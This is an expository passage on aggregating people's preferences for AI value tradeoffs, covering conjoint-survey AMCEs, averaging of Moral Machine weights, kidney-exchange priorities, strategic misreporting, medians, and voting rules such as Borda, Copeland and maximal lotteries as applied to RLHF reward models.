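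The weakest premise is that we can compare the strength of preferences between people. Mühlbacher, Zweifel and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)*, explain why choices alone don't allow this. Suppose a researcher assigns the values 10, 20 and 30 to three levels of one attribute, and 20, 40 and 60 to three levels of another. The second attribute looks twice as important, but a person will choose an option that has the best level of both whichever numbers the researcher uses. Mühlbacher and colleagues conclude that observed choices provide neither an absolute scale nor a basis for comparing such numbers between individuals.

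The AMCE makes the comparison anyway by adding one person's points to another's. In the clinic's +6.25 for being younger, age-first respondents contribute +15 points and the 70% who prefer older patients contribute −8.75. Suppose that 70% have twice as much at stake in who gets the appointment. If we count their points double, the sum becomes 15 − 17.5 = −2.5. Everyone's answers would be the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from the survey which sum is right.

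A good reply is that giving everyone's ranking the same range is fair, much as giving everyone one vote is fair. But this defends the AMCE as a way of treating people equally, so a designer who accepts it has decided not to give more influence to people with more at stake. That designer can't also claim that the AMCE respects those who care most.

Finally, the argument assumes that people who care more should have more influence. This moral claim is doubtful in some cases, such as when a respondent cares intensely about denying appointments to a group they dislike.

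The argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the AMCE gives people more influence over the survey attributes they rank as most important.

### What one answer per person can reveal

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove how much a designer can learn from people who each answer only one or two questions. In their model, each person has a "type", which is a weight vector, and prefers the option with the higher weighted sum. They make three main assumptions:

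- Every type has length one, meaning that the squares of its weights add up to 1.
- The designer can find two options that differ in any chosen direction, such as much more privacy and slightly less detail.
- The designer can question a large number of people drawn from the population.

One comparison per person is then enough to find the option with the highest total welfare, which is the sum of everyone's scores. The designer chooses the direction q of each comparison at random. A person accepts half of all directions, and these are centred on the person's own type, so their average points towards that type. Averaging over people gives

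average type = (1 / c) × average of (answer × q)

where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and c is a known constant that depends only on the number of attributes. For two attributes it is 1/π. Multiplying the average type by an option's attributes gives that option's average welfare.

Suppose 60% of people care almost only about privacy, with types very close to (1, 0), and 40% care almost only about detail, with types very close to (0, 1). Everyone accepts more of both, 60% accept more privacy with less detail, and 40% accept more detail with less privacy. The formula turns these shares into an average type of (0.6, 0.4). If one answer scores 3 on privacy and 0 on detail, and another scores 1 and 4, average welfare is 1.8 for the first and 2.2 for the second. The designer should choose the second because its average welfare is higher, even though 60% of people prefer the first.

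This result depends on the assumption that all types have the same length. Ge and colleagues need it because multiplying all of a person's weights by ten doesn't change their rankings. Suppose the people who care about privacy really have weights three times as large, perhaps because many of them are in danger. The two answers then have average welfare of 5.4 and 3.4, so the first should win. But every survey response would be the same as before. The "highest total welfare" in the theorem is therefore the highest total after everyone's stakes are set equal.

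Ge and colleagues extend the result to noisy answers, including those that follow a Bradley-Terry model, but only if a given difference in score leads to the same choice probabilities for everyone. The people above don't meet this condition because some answer more noisily than others.

Being able to ask about every direction also matters. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the win rate on a single pair of options doesn't reveal which has the higher welfare, unless the chance of choosing an option rises linearly with its advantage. For example, if a third of people score the first option 3.89 points higher, they might choose it 98% of the time, while the rest score it 1.05 points lower and choose it 26% of the time. Each option then wins half of the choices, but the first scores 0.6 points higher on average.

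Even in the model of Ge and colleagues, one comparison per person isn't enough to measure how much people disagree. The next table compares two populations. In the first, half the people want more privacy, half want less, and nobody cares about detail. In the second, half want more detail, half want less, and nobody cares about privacy.

| Question | Split on privacy | Split on detail |
|---|---|---|
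| Any single comparison | 50% choose each option | 50% choose each option |
| Two comparisons for the same person: more privacy and more detail, or less of both; then more privacy and less detail, or the reverse | Everyone who chooses more privacy in one also does so in the other | Everyone who chooses more privacy in one chooses less in the other |
| Do you strongly prefer the more private answer? | 50% say yes | Nobody says yes |

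A designer can't tell from single comparisons whether people are indifferent to privacy or deeply divided over it. Making the assistant more private would please half of a divided population and upset the other half, while an indifferent population wouldn't mind. Total welfare is the same in both cases, since the divided population's gains and losses cancel out. But a designer who wants to avoid large losses might subtract a penalty for the spread of people's scores, as in one of the objectives that Ge and colleagues study, and would then need to know which population they have.

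Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person recover the whole distribution of types, not just its average and spread. One graded answer per person also suffices for almost any threshold of what counts as "strongly", but this requires the designer to know how large each difference is and everyone to apply the same threshold.

These results describe what a designer could learn from unlimited data. With two questions per person, the number of people that Ge and colleagues' method needs to estimate the average and spread grows only slightly faster than the number of attributes. For estimating how lopsided the distribution is, their upper bound on the number of people needed grows with roughly the eleventh power of the number of attributes if each person answers two questions, and with roughly the square if each answers three.

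An ordinary conjoint survey asks each person several questions, so it contains linked answers of the kind that Ge and colleagues use, although the AMCE doesn't use the links. However, conjoint surveys don't usually satisfy the assumption about directions. If privacy and detail each have two levels, someone with a weight of 3 on privacy and 1 on detail will give the same error-free answers as someone with weights of 30 and 1. To tell them apart, the designer would need finer levels, so that some questions could trade a small loss of privacy for a large gain in detail.

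### Collecting more than a forced choice

Asking people to rank several profiles is the best-tested way to get more information from each respondent. In *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*, Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026) convert each ranking into all the pairwise choices it implies, then estimate AMCEs in the usual way. A ranking of four profiles gives six choices. This method assumes that people's rankings are internally consistent and that how they order two profiles doesn't depend on which other profiles are shown.

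In the first of two experiments, 2,211 people evaluated political candidates and government budgets. Some chose between two profiles in six rounds, and others ranked three profiles in four rounds, so everyone saw 12 profiles on each topic. Ranking made the standard errors 12% smaller for candidates and 13% smaller for budgets. In the second experiment, 2,837 people evaluated two, four or six candidates at a time in four rounds. Standard errors were 42% smaller with four candidates than with two, and 55% smaller with six. A forced-choice survey would need about three times as many respondents to match the precision of ranking four candidates at a time.

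Part of this gain comes from showing people more profiles. But when Robinson and colleagues compared one ranking of six candidates with three choices between pairs, the ranking's standard errors were still 30% smaller. Ranking takes longer per round, but rankings of four gave 32% more precision per minute than forced choices.

Rankings also contained more mistakes. When people saw two of the same candidates again, about 13% of those who had chosen between pairs reversed their earlier preference, compared with about 22% of those who had ranked four or six. Removing people with inconsistent answers hardly changed the AMCEs. Robinson and colleagues recommend four profiles for most purposes.

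To check whether the extra answers reflected real preferences, Robinson and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to vote for each candidate. Within each person, the correlation between these ratings and the choice or ranking was 0.47 with two candidates, 0.60 with four and 0.65 with six. This is good evidence that the middle places in a ranking are not just noise. They describe the benefit of rankings as more data of the same kind, and their tests support this. Rankings measure relative importance more precisely but do not show stakes. The ratings don't show stakes either, because a person can be certain how to vote without minding much who wins.

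Unlike a ranking, graded answers such as "slightly prefer" or "strongly prefer" indicate the size of the gap between two options. But people use the words and numbers differently. Mühlbacher and colleagues note that a ten-point difference on a rating scale can reflect a large difference for one person and a small one for another. They add that people tend to rate everything as important, and that response styles vary between countries. A designer could tie "strongly" to a concrete sacrifice, such as waiting an extra minute for a private answer. This would make the word's meaning more uniform, but waiting a minute bothers some people more than others.

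Response times are easier to collect, because survey software can record them without extra questions. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time people take to choose can carry information about intensity that the choice does not. The idea is that people decide quickly when they clearly prefer one option. But a quick answer may also come from someone who hasn't read the question, and a slow one from someone who takes it seriously. Robinson and colleagues found that the time people spent did not predict whether their answers were inconsistent, so speed is not a simple measure of carelessness. Because people read at different speeds, comparing one person's times across questions of similar length is more informative than comparing times between people. Even then, a fast choice shows only that the gap between the two options was large relative to that person's uncertainty.

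Quadratic voting gives each respondent a budget of credits to divide among several issues. Casting v votes on an issue takes v² credits, so each additional vote takes more credits than the last. Suppose a person has 100 credits and weights of 3 for detail and 4 for privacy. If every vote has the same influence, the best plan is to choose v₁ votes for detail and v₂ for privacy that maximise 3v₁ + 4v₂ while keeping v₁² + v₂² at 100. This gives six votes for detail and eight for privacy, the same ratio as the weights.

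One response shows the ratio directly, which is an advantage over forced choice, although respondents must understand the costs and plan their spending. But a person with weights of 30 and 40 would also cast six and eight votes, because the fixed budget scales everyone's weights to the same length, as Ge and colleagues do by assumption. If people could save credits for other topics, their spending would show how much they care about the assistant compared with those topics, but not how much they care compared with other people.

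To learn what is at stake for respondents, a designer has to ask about their circumstances as well as their preferences. A single question about what would happen if the assistant revealed their address could distinguish between a respondent who is in hiding and one who dislikes junk mail. Someone would then have to judge how much more weight to give the danger than the annoyance.

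## Averaging people's weights

When a survey gives each respondent a separate weight vector, the simplest way to combine them is to average each weight. The heart transplant project did this, and so did the first attempt to turn the Moral Machine answers into a decision rule. Averaging works well when people broadly agree, but when they form opposed groups, the smaller group wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and groups can gain by misreporting what they want.

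### From 1.3 million voters to one vector

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 Moral Machine decisions by 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters. They described each outcome by 23 features: whether the victims are passengers, whether they are crossing legally, the number of each of the 20 characters among them, and the total number of victims.

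They first fitted a model to each voter. It gives the chance of choosing outcome x over outcome z as

Φ(w · (x − z))

where w is the voter's weight vector, w · (x − z) is the weighted sum of the differences between the outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logit curve. The fitted w is the one that makes the voter's actual answers most probable.

Next they took the mean of all 1.3 million vectors. They would have preferred a single model that reproduced the full mix of the voters' rankings, but found no direct way to calculate one. They did prove that the mean vector gives every outcome a score as close as possible to the average of the voters' scores. They averaged the vectors in advance because a car with failed brakes has no time to run a million models. When a dilemma arises, the system multiplies each outcome's features by the mean weights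 and picks the outcome with the highest sum.

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that when certain voting rules are applied to the rankings that the averaged model generates, the model's highest-scoring option always wins or ties for first. This holds for any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar rules, including the Borda rule, meet these conditions.

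The rankings in the theorem come from the averaged model, which treats the population as random variation around one vector. If the real voters belong to two opposed camps, averaging removes the camps before any voting rule is applied. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the real voters would elect the same option under every voting rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested this more directly in a simulation. On 3,000 dilemmas, they compared the averaged model's choice with the Borda winner among rankings drawn from the individual models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This is good evidence that averaging lost little, provided the individual models were right.

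Those models are the weaker part of the system, because each voter gave only about 14 answers and each model has 23 weights. If the 14 comparisons are linearly independent, some set of weights predicts every answer correctly, and scaling those weights up always improves the fit, so the answers don't determine a unique set of weights. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few. In their simulations with 20 features, models fitted to 30 answers per person led to the right winner among five options 75% of the time, compared with 88% for models fitted to 100 answers. Noothigattu and colleagues also point to later work that made better predictions from the Moral Machine data by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution.

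### Kidney exchange, where weights only break ties

A second project combined people's responses at an earlier stage. In a kidney exchange, patients who are medically incompatible with their willing donors swap donors, and an algorithm decides the matches. For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues first asked 100 people which characteristics ought to affect a patient's priority. They then showed 289 others all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

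Freedman and colleagues pooled all 8,092 answers and fitted one Bradley-Terry score per patient profile, without fitting a separate set of scores for each respondent. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank scored 1, the same patient with cancer scored 0.236, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer scored 0.003.

The original algorithm finds a set of swaps that gives as many patients as possible a kidney, and chooses arbitrarily if several sets tie. The new version also finds the maximum number of patients first, but then chooses, from the sets that reach it, the one whose patients have the highest total score. The scores therefore cannot reduce the number of patients matched on a given day.

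In simulations of five years of matching, both versions matched about 62% of patient-donor pairs. The new version matched pairs with the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. Almost all of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. This made hardly any difference, because the scores only break ties and so only the order of the profiles mattered. The sizes of the scores would matter in a system that maximised the total score. The seven lower scores add up to about 0.48, so such a system would give a kidney to one patient with the top profile rather than to seven patients, one with each of the other profiles. With the nearly equal numbers, it would choose the seven. Freedman and colleagues thought it inappropriate to use the scores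 in this way, because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients.

### How often a minority wins

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines the averaging step in a population of two groups. Everyone in a group has the same weight vector, and all vectors have length one. The main measure is how many disputes between the groups the minority wins.

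Suppose 70% of respondents care only about privacy and want an AI assistant to choose the more private of two draft answers. The other 30% care only about detail. The first group's weights on privacy and detail form the vector (1, 0), and the second group's form (0, 1). The two vectors are 90 degrees apart, and their average, weighted by group size, is (0.7, 0.3).

Each case is a pair of drafts that differ in some direction. If cases are spread evenly over all directions, the share of cases in which two vectors rank the drafts differently is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The two groups' vectors are 90 degrees apart, so the groups disagree on half of all cases. The average is about 23 degrees from the majority's vector, so it matches the minority's choice in 23/90, or about 26%, of these disputes.

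In general, for a minority with share α whose vector is at an angle θ from the majority's, the average lies at an angle φ from the majority's vector, where

tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

and the minority wins φ/θ of the disputes. The table gives the results for a 30% minority.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
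| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than 30%, and its share falls as the groups move further apart. At 150 degrees, its vector is (−0.87, 0.5), so it wants less privacy and more detail. Its preference for less privacy partly cancels the majority's preference for more, which shortens the average vector without turning it, so only the minority's preference for more detail turns the average towards the minority.

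These shares depend on the mix of cases. With the average of (0.7, 0.3), the minority wins a dispute when the drafts differ more than about 2.3 times as much on detail as on privacy. It therefore wins no disputes if the two differences are always equal, and all of them if the difference in detail is always three times as large. The shares also depend on the vectors having equal lengths. Because of the scale problem, a group that answers more consistently gets longer fitted vectors and more influence.

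### When groups misreport

A group that knows its answers will be averaged may do better by misreporting them. In the 90-degree example, the minority wants detail and can pretend to dislike privacy as well. If the majority answers honestly, the minority's best false report is (−0.43, 0.90), which raises the share of disputes it wins from 26% to 28%.

The majority can gain much more by claiming to dislike detail. If it reports (0.90, −0.43), the average becomes (0.63, 0), so the system ignores detail and the majority wins every dispute. The minority can't raise the average weight on detail above zero, because its honest report already gives detail the most weight that a vector of length one allows.

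This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither group could do better by changing only its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium where neither group chooses its report at random, the majority wins all the disputes. They also show that this kind of equilibrium doesn't always exist.

Whether an equilibrium exists depends on the size of the minority and the angle between the groups. If each group wants the system to match its views in as many cases as possible, the two-dimensional example has an equilibrium when the angle is at most 180° − arcsin(α / (1 − α)), where α is the minority's share. For a 30% minority, this limit is about 155 degrees. If the groups care only about disputed cases, it is about 129 degrees. Above the limit, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the outcome depends on which group adjusts last.

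The argument assumes that each group acts as a single agent, knows what the other is reporting, and can't report a vector with length greater than 1. Ordinary respondents rarely know how others will answer, and one person among a million has little effect on a mean. But a campaign group could easily tell its supporters how to answer a survey on a public website that doesn't limit the number of sessions.

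Each person affects the average more when few people take part, as is common when companies train language models on human comparisons. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two people, one who cares only about the first attribute and one who cares only about the second. One answer offers half a unit of each attribute, and another offers three quarters of a unit of the first and nothing of the second. If both people report their weights honestly, as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first answer wins, with a total value of 1. If the first person instead reports (1, −1), the weights on the second attribute cancel and the second answer wins. The first person's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the total falls to 0.75.

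Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one dishonest person can make a welfare-averaging method choose an almost worthless option by claiming to care strongly about an attribute that matters to nobody. Because nobody else gives that attribute any weight, the false weight can decide the result.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof rule for k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. Such a rule must follow one fixed person, choose between the same two options every time, or choose randomly among rules of these kinds. A designer who wants protection against misreporting must therefore accept some loss of welfare or rely on assumptions about the options.

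### Medians and randomised dictatorship

Two alternatives to the mean give people less reason to misreport their weights. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each weight separately. Randomised dictatorship draws one respondent at random for each case and follows that person's weights. The table applies both to the two-group example. "Total score" is the average margin by which people score the chosen draft above the rejected one, as a percentage of the margin under the mean.

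| Rule | Disputes the minority wins, 90° | Disputes the minority wins, 150° | Total score, 90° | Total score, 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 26% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0% | 0% | 92% | 95% |
| Randomised dictatorship | 30% | 30% | 76% | 47% |

The minority's weights have no effect on the median. More than half of the respondents have the majority's vector, so the median of every weight is the majority's value. The minority can't change this by misreporting, and the majority has no reason to misreport. The median therefore gives the same result as the mean in equilibrium, but without anyone having to lie.

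The geometric median also equals the majority's vector here. It is the vector with the smallest total distance to everyone's vectors. The two medians differ when no group has a majority. Suppose three respondents each care about a different attribute, with vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which gives the system no basis for any decision, while the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) notes that the geometric median always lies within the range spanned by people's vectors, but that the coordinate-wise median resists misreporting better.

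Kleine Buening and colleagues base their method on the coordinate-wise median. They fit a vector of weights to each person's answers, allow for the uncertainty in each fit, and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable median consistent with the data. The method gives people little reason to lie if the system can adjust each attribute independently and everyone has answered enough varied questions. They also prove that the welfare it achieves approaches the optimum as people and answers are added, but the proof relies on the median getting close to the mean, which doesn't happen in the two-group example however many people take part.

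Randomised dictatorship gives the minority its proportional share at any angle, and nobody gains by lying, because a person's report affects the decision only if the system draws that person. But it treats identical cases differently, which would be hard to defend to a patient who lost an appointment in the draw. It also misses compromises. If one draft scores 10 on privacy and 0 on detail, another 0 and 10, and a third 9 and 9, each group's favourite is one of the first two. Randomised dictatorship therefore never picks the third draft, even though everybody considers it nearly as good as their favourite. Using the mean weights does pick it.

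*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), a follow-up to the kidney study, comes close to this rule. It used the same answers to estimate the distribution of weights across people. For each patient-donor pair that joins the exchange, the system draws a new weight vector from this distribution and uses it to score the possible recipients of that donor's kidney. Recipients had an average rank of 3.24 out of 8 in the drawn preferences, where 1 is best, compared with 3.66 under the single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. About 62% of patients got a match in each of the three versions.

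Freedman concludes that drawing weights satisfies the population's preferences better. The evidence is limited, because the ranks come from the same drawn weights that the new algorithm was designed to satisfy. A fairer test would be to ask new respondents to judge the resulting matches.

Researchers who train language models have proposed keeping several vectors or reward functions instead of one. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) warns that merging varied views into one target marginalises minorities, and studies how to reduce a population's preferences to a small, diverse set. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small set of reward functions that together reproduce how people's judgments divide on each pair. This preserves information that the mean discards. But a clinic with one appointment must still choose one patient. If it keeps both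 groups' vectors and weights their votes by group size, the majority always wins. If it draws one vector at random, the method is again randomised dictatorship. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that representing people's differences does not determine what a system should do about them.

### Merging attribute by attribute

If a system can set every attribute independently, following the coordinate-wise median of people's weights is equivalent to taking a separate majority vote on each attribute. This can leave most people unhappy with the combined result.

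Suppose five people answer three yes-or-no questions: whether an assistant should by default add safety warnings, suggest alternatives, and refer users to a professional.

| Person | Warnings | Alternatives | Referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |
| 5 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | No |

"No" wins each question three to two, yet three of the five people each disagree with two of the three outcomes. This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same example with the answers reversed, and points out that the opposite package would win a direct vote. Here, people 1, 2 and 3 would all vote for "yes" on everything over "no" on everything.

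The mean doesn't avoid the problem. If "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1, the average is −0.2 on every question, so the mean also gives three noes. This result has some merit because it agrees with 9 of the 15 individual answers, while three yeses would agree with only 6. Those 9 come from two people who get all three answers they want and three people who get one each.

A small change can satisfy far more people, with total agreement falling only from 9 to 8. If the assistant refers users to a professional but does neither of the other things, four of the five people agree with it on two of the three questions. Baharav and colleagues prove that when everyone shares the same weights for the questions, some package always has at least as many supporters as opponents and agrees with the separate majorities on more than half of the total weight. This guarantee fails when people's weights differ,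 even if there are only two different sets of weights.

Designers can check in advance whether the paradox is possible. It can't occur if the majorities average at least 75%, a rule that *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) describes and Baharav and colleagues extend to weighted questions. It also can't occur if no two people differ on more than about 41% of the questions, according to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023). The example above meets neither condition, since its majorities average 60% and its first two people differ on 67% of the questions.

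### The case for averaging

The mean has a clear justification when the weights are comparable between people, because the option it ranks first then has the highest average welfare. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related result for language models, in which the best single policy for people with different preferences maximises the average reward across types of people. It notes that maximising this average may require knowing who gave which answer, which training data often don't show. Conjoint surveys normally record which respondent gave each answer.

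Averaging also uses strength of preference, at least in the sense of relative importance. In the 90-degree example, the minority wins the disputes in which the drafts differ much more on detail than on privacy, which are also where it has the most to gain, assuming everyone's weight vector has the same length. The median doesn't use this information, and randomised dictatorship uses only which draft the drawn person prefers. A designer who objects that the minority should win 30% of disputes is asking for proportionality, a different goal from maximising welfare.

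When people broadly agree, the choice of rule matters much less. With groups 30 degrees apart, the mean matches the majority's view in 95% of all cases and the minority's in 88%. Random errors in individual vectors also tend to cancel in a large sample, as Noothigattu and colleagues argue. But averaging doesn't remove errors that most people share, such as those caused by a question that misleads everyone in the same way.

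Before choosing a rule, a designer can find out which situation applies by comparing the mean's choices with those of the individual models. This takes little extra work, and the mean is a single vector that anyone can publish and inspect. Noothigattu and colleagues' 98.2% match suggests that their fitted voters weren't split into two groups with very different weights. In the 90-degree example, the mean would match the majority's choice in only 87% of cases. A low match rate is a reason to look for groups in the data and to report how often each group loses under the proposed weights.

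## Choosing a voting rule for pairwise answers

Designers can apply a voting rule directly to people's choices instead of estimating a weight vector for each person, and many do so without realising it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models on human comparisons, developers pool everyone's answers and fit a single set of scores to them. This amounts to a voting rule, and other rules can pick a different winner from the same answers.

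### A hundred people and three drafts

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together. Its designers have drafted three answers: a direct one, a cautious one with warnings and fewer details, and a refusal. They ask 100 people to compare the answers, and these people fall into three groups.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
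| 55 | Direct | Cautious | Refusal |
| 35 | Cautious | Refusal | Direct |
| 10 | Refusal | Cautious | Direct |

If the designers hold a majority vote on each pair, the direct answer beats each of the others by 55 to 45. An option that beats every other option in these votes is called a Condorcet winner.

The cautious answer wins under the Borda rule because nobody ranks it last. It scores 135 points, against 110 for the direct answer and 55 for the refusal.

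A pooled Bradley-Terry model treats the 100 people as one inconsistent person and gives each draft a score. If every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.36 for the cautious answer, 0 for the direct one and −0.80 for the refusal.

| Pair | Actual share | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious over direct | 45% | 59% |
| Cautious over refusal | 90% | 76% |
| Direct over refusal | 55% | 69% |

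The model is wrong about every pair, and it reverses the majority on the first. But it gets each draft's total right. For the cautious answer, 59 + 76 and 45 + 90 both equal 135. Halpern and colleagues explain that when each option can have any score, an option's predicted wins always equal its actual wins at the best fit. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the scores follow the Borda order. The kidney exchange study fitted one score per patient profile to answers on all 28 pairs, so its scores put the profiles in Borda order too.

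Many developers first replace the answers on each pair with the majority's answer, treating the minority's as noise. This step changes the winner. The direct answer now has two wins, the cautious one has one and the refusal has none, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks the direct answer first. Halpern and colleagues identify this procedure as the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

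Randomised dictatorship here means drawing a person at random and using their first choice, so the assistant would give the direct answer 55% of the time, the cautious answer 35% and the refusal 10%.

Majority voting doesn't always produce a winner, because the results can form a cycle, as they did for the clinic's patients. A maximal lottery handles this by choosing among the options at random, with probabilities set so that no option or mix of options beats the lottery on average. If A beats B by 20 percentage points, B beats C by 40 and C beats A by 10, the lottery chooses A 57% of the time, B 14% and C 29%. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. Training a language model towards this result is called Nash learning from human feedback.

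### Four criteria

Voting theorists compare rules by criteria that a good rule might be expected to meet. Four matter most here:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- Condorcet consistency: if one option beats every other in a majority vote, the rule chooses it.
- Indifference to near-copies: adding an option almost identical to an existing one doesn't change how the rule treats the others.
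- Fair share: the rule chooses each group's favourite with a probability that reflects the group's size.

| Rule | Unanimity | Condorcet consistency | Indifference to near-copies | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | Not if there is a cycle | No |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | Yes | For exact copies only | No |
| Borda, or pooled Bradley-Terry with a free score per option | Yes | No | No | No |
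| Pooled Bradley-Terry with one weight per attribute | No | No | No | No |
| Randomised dictatorship | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No rule could meet all four criteria. Condorcet consistency requires the assistant to give the direct answer every time, so the 45 people who rank it last never get an answer they prefer. A designer therefore has to decide whether a majority should always prevail or a minority should sometimes get its way.

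### How near-copies change a Borda winner

Designers who draft answers with a language model may easily get several versions of the same one. Suppose they add clumsier copies of one draft, and everyone ranks the copies just below the original.

| Drafts in the pool | Direct | Cautious | Refusal | Borda winner | Majority winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original three | 110 | 135 | 55 | Cautious | Direct |
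| With one copy of the direct answer | 210 | 180 | 100 | Direct | Direct |
| With nine copies of the refusal | 605 | 945 | 955 | Refusal | Direct |

Any of the three drafts can win under Borda, even though nobody changes how they rank the three. In the last row, 90 people still prefer the cautious answer to the refusal, but each gives it only one more point than the refusal, for a total of 90. The other ten people rank the refusal above the cautious answer with all nine copies in between, so each gives the refusal ten more points, for a total of 100. The refusal therefore finishes ten points ahead of the cautious answer.

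*Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* (Nehring 2018) shows that enough inferior copies of an option can overturn any majority. If a share m of people prefer the less popular of two options, that option wins once it and its copies number at least 1/m. A 10% minority therefore needs ten versions of its option, including the original.

Showing some options more often than others can also change the winner. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) notes that this has the same effect as adding exact copies of those options. A pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks the direct answer first if it appears seven times as often as each of the other two and the two sides of each comparison are drawn independently.

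The AMCE follows Borda scores, so conjoint surveys have the same weakness. Including three nearly identical kinds of refusal as levels of an attribute changes the set of alternatives that every other level is compared with.

Halpern and colleagues describe a partial solution that weights each response by how much of the range of possible responses it represents. If the ten refusals share the weight of one draft, the cautious answer wins again. But the designer must choose how to measure the similarity of two responses. A measure based on wording might treat a polite refusal and a blunt one as different, while one based on content would treat them as copies.

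### When the data omit why people differ

Pooled answers usually don't record who gave them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't available to the model that learns from them, such as a respondent's identity, income or instructions. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with hidden context still ranks options by Borda score.

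Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about it, and the other 20% gain 10. Users gain an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units if the chatbot includes the information, but 80% of the survey answers favour leaving it out. The fitted model therefore scores chatbot responses higher when they omit it.

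Borda scores ignore how large each person's gain is. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that this can be an advantage, because it could be dangerous to let the people with the most extreme preferences decide.

The fitted scores rank the options by average welfare if the variation between people is random, independent and similarly distributed for every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover this order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

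They tested the effect of hidden context on a dataset in which some people had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They trained one reward model on all the answers without including which question each person had been asked. They then gave it pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model scored the harmful response above the safe one in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the judgments of harm. But the model trained only on harm was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers.

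Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained models to estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree or are judging by different standards. When they ranked responses by the bottom of this range, one model preferred the harmful response in only 13% of cases. It recognised the more helpful of two ordinary answers 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model trained on the same data. Ranking this way makes the model more careful where judgments conflict, but a designer must still decide whose judgment should prevail.

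### When one set of weights must cover every option

The link to Borda holds if each option can have any score, but designers of value tradeoffs usually want one weight per attribute. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove that a linear Bradley-Terry model can then violate unanimity, ranking one option above another that every respondent prefers.

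Suppose everyone wants clearer answers, but 60% of people want more detail and 40% want less, and everyone cares more about detail than about clarity. The survey has three kinds of question:

- In 1,000 questions, one answer is one step more detailed, and 60% choose it.
- In another 1,000, one answer is two steps more detailed and one step clearer, and 60% choose it.
- In 20 questions, one answer is one step clearer and the two are equally detailed. Everyone chooses the clearer one.

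The best-fitting weights are about 0.32 for detail and −0.18 for clarity. A system using these weights would choose the less clear of two equally detailed answers, which nobody wants.

This happens because, in the model, a bigger gap in detail produces a bigger majority. The actual majority stays at 60% because people are firmly divided, so the fitted model offsets the gap with a negative weight on clarity. The 20 unanimous answers are too few to correct this. The questions in this example are very unevenly distributed, but Ge and colleagues prove that unanimity can fail even when everyone compares every pair. The same is true of other common ways of fitting the weights.

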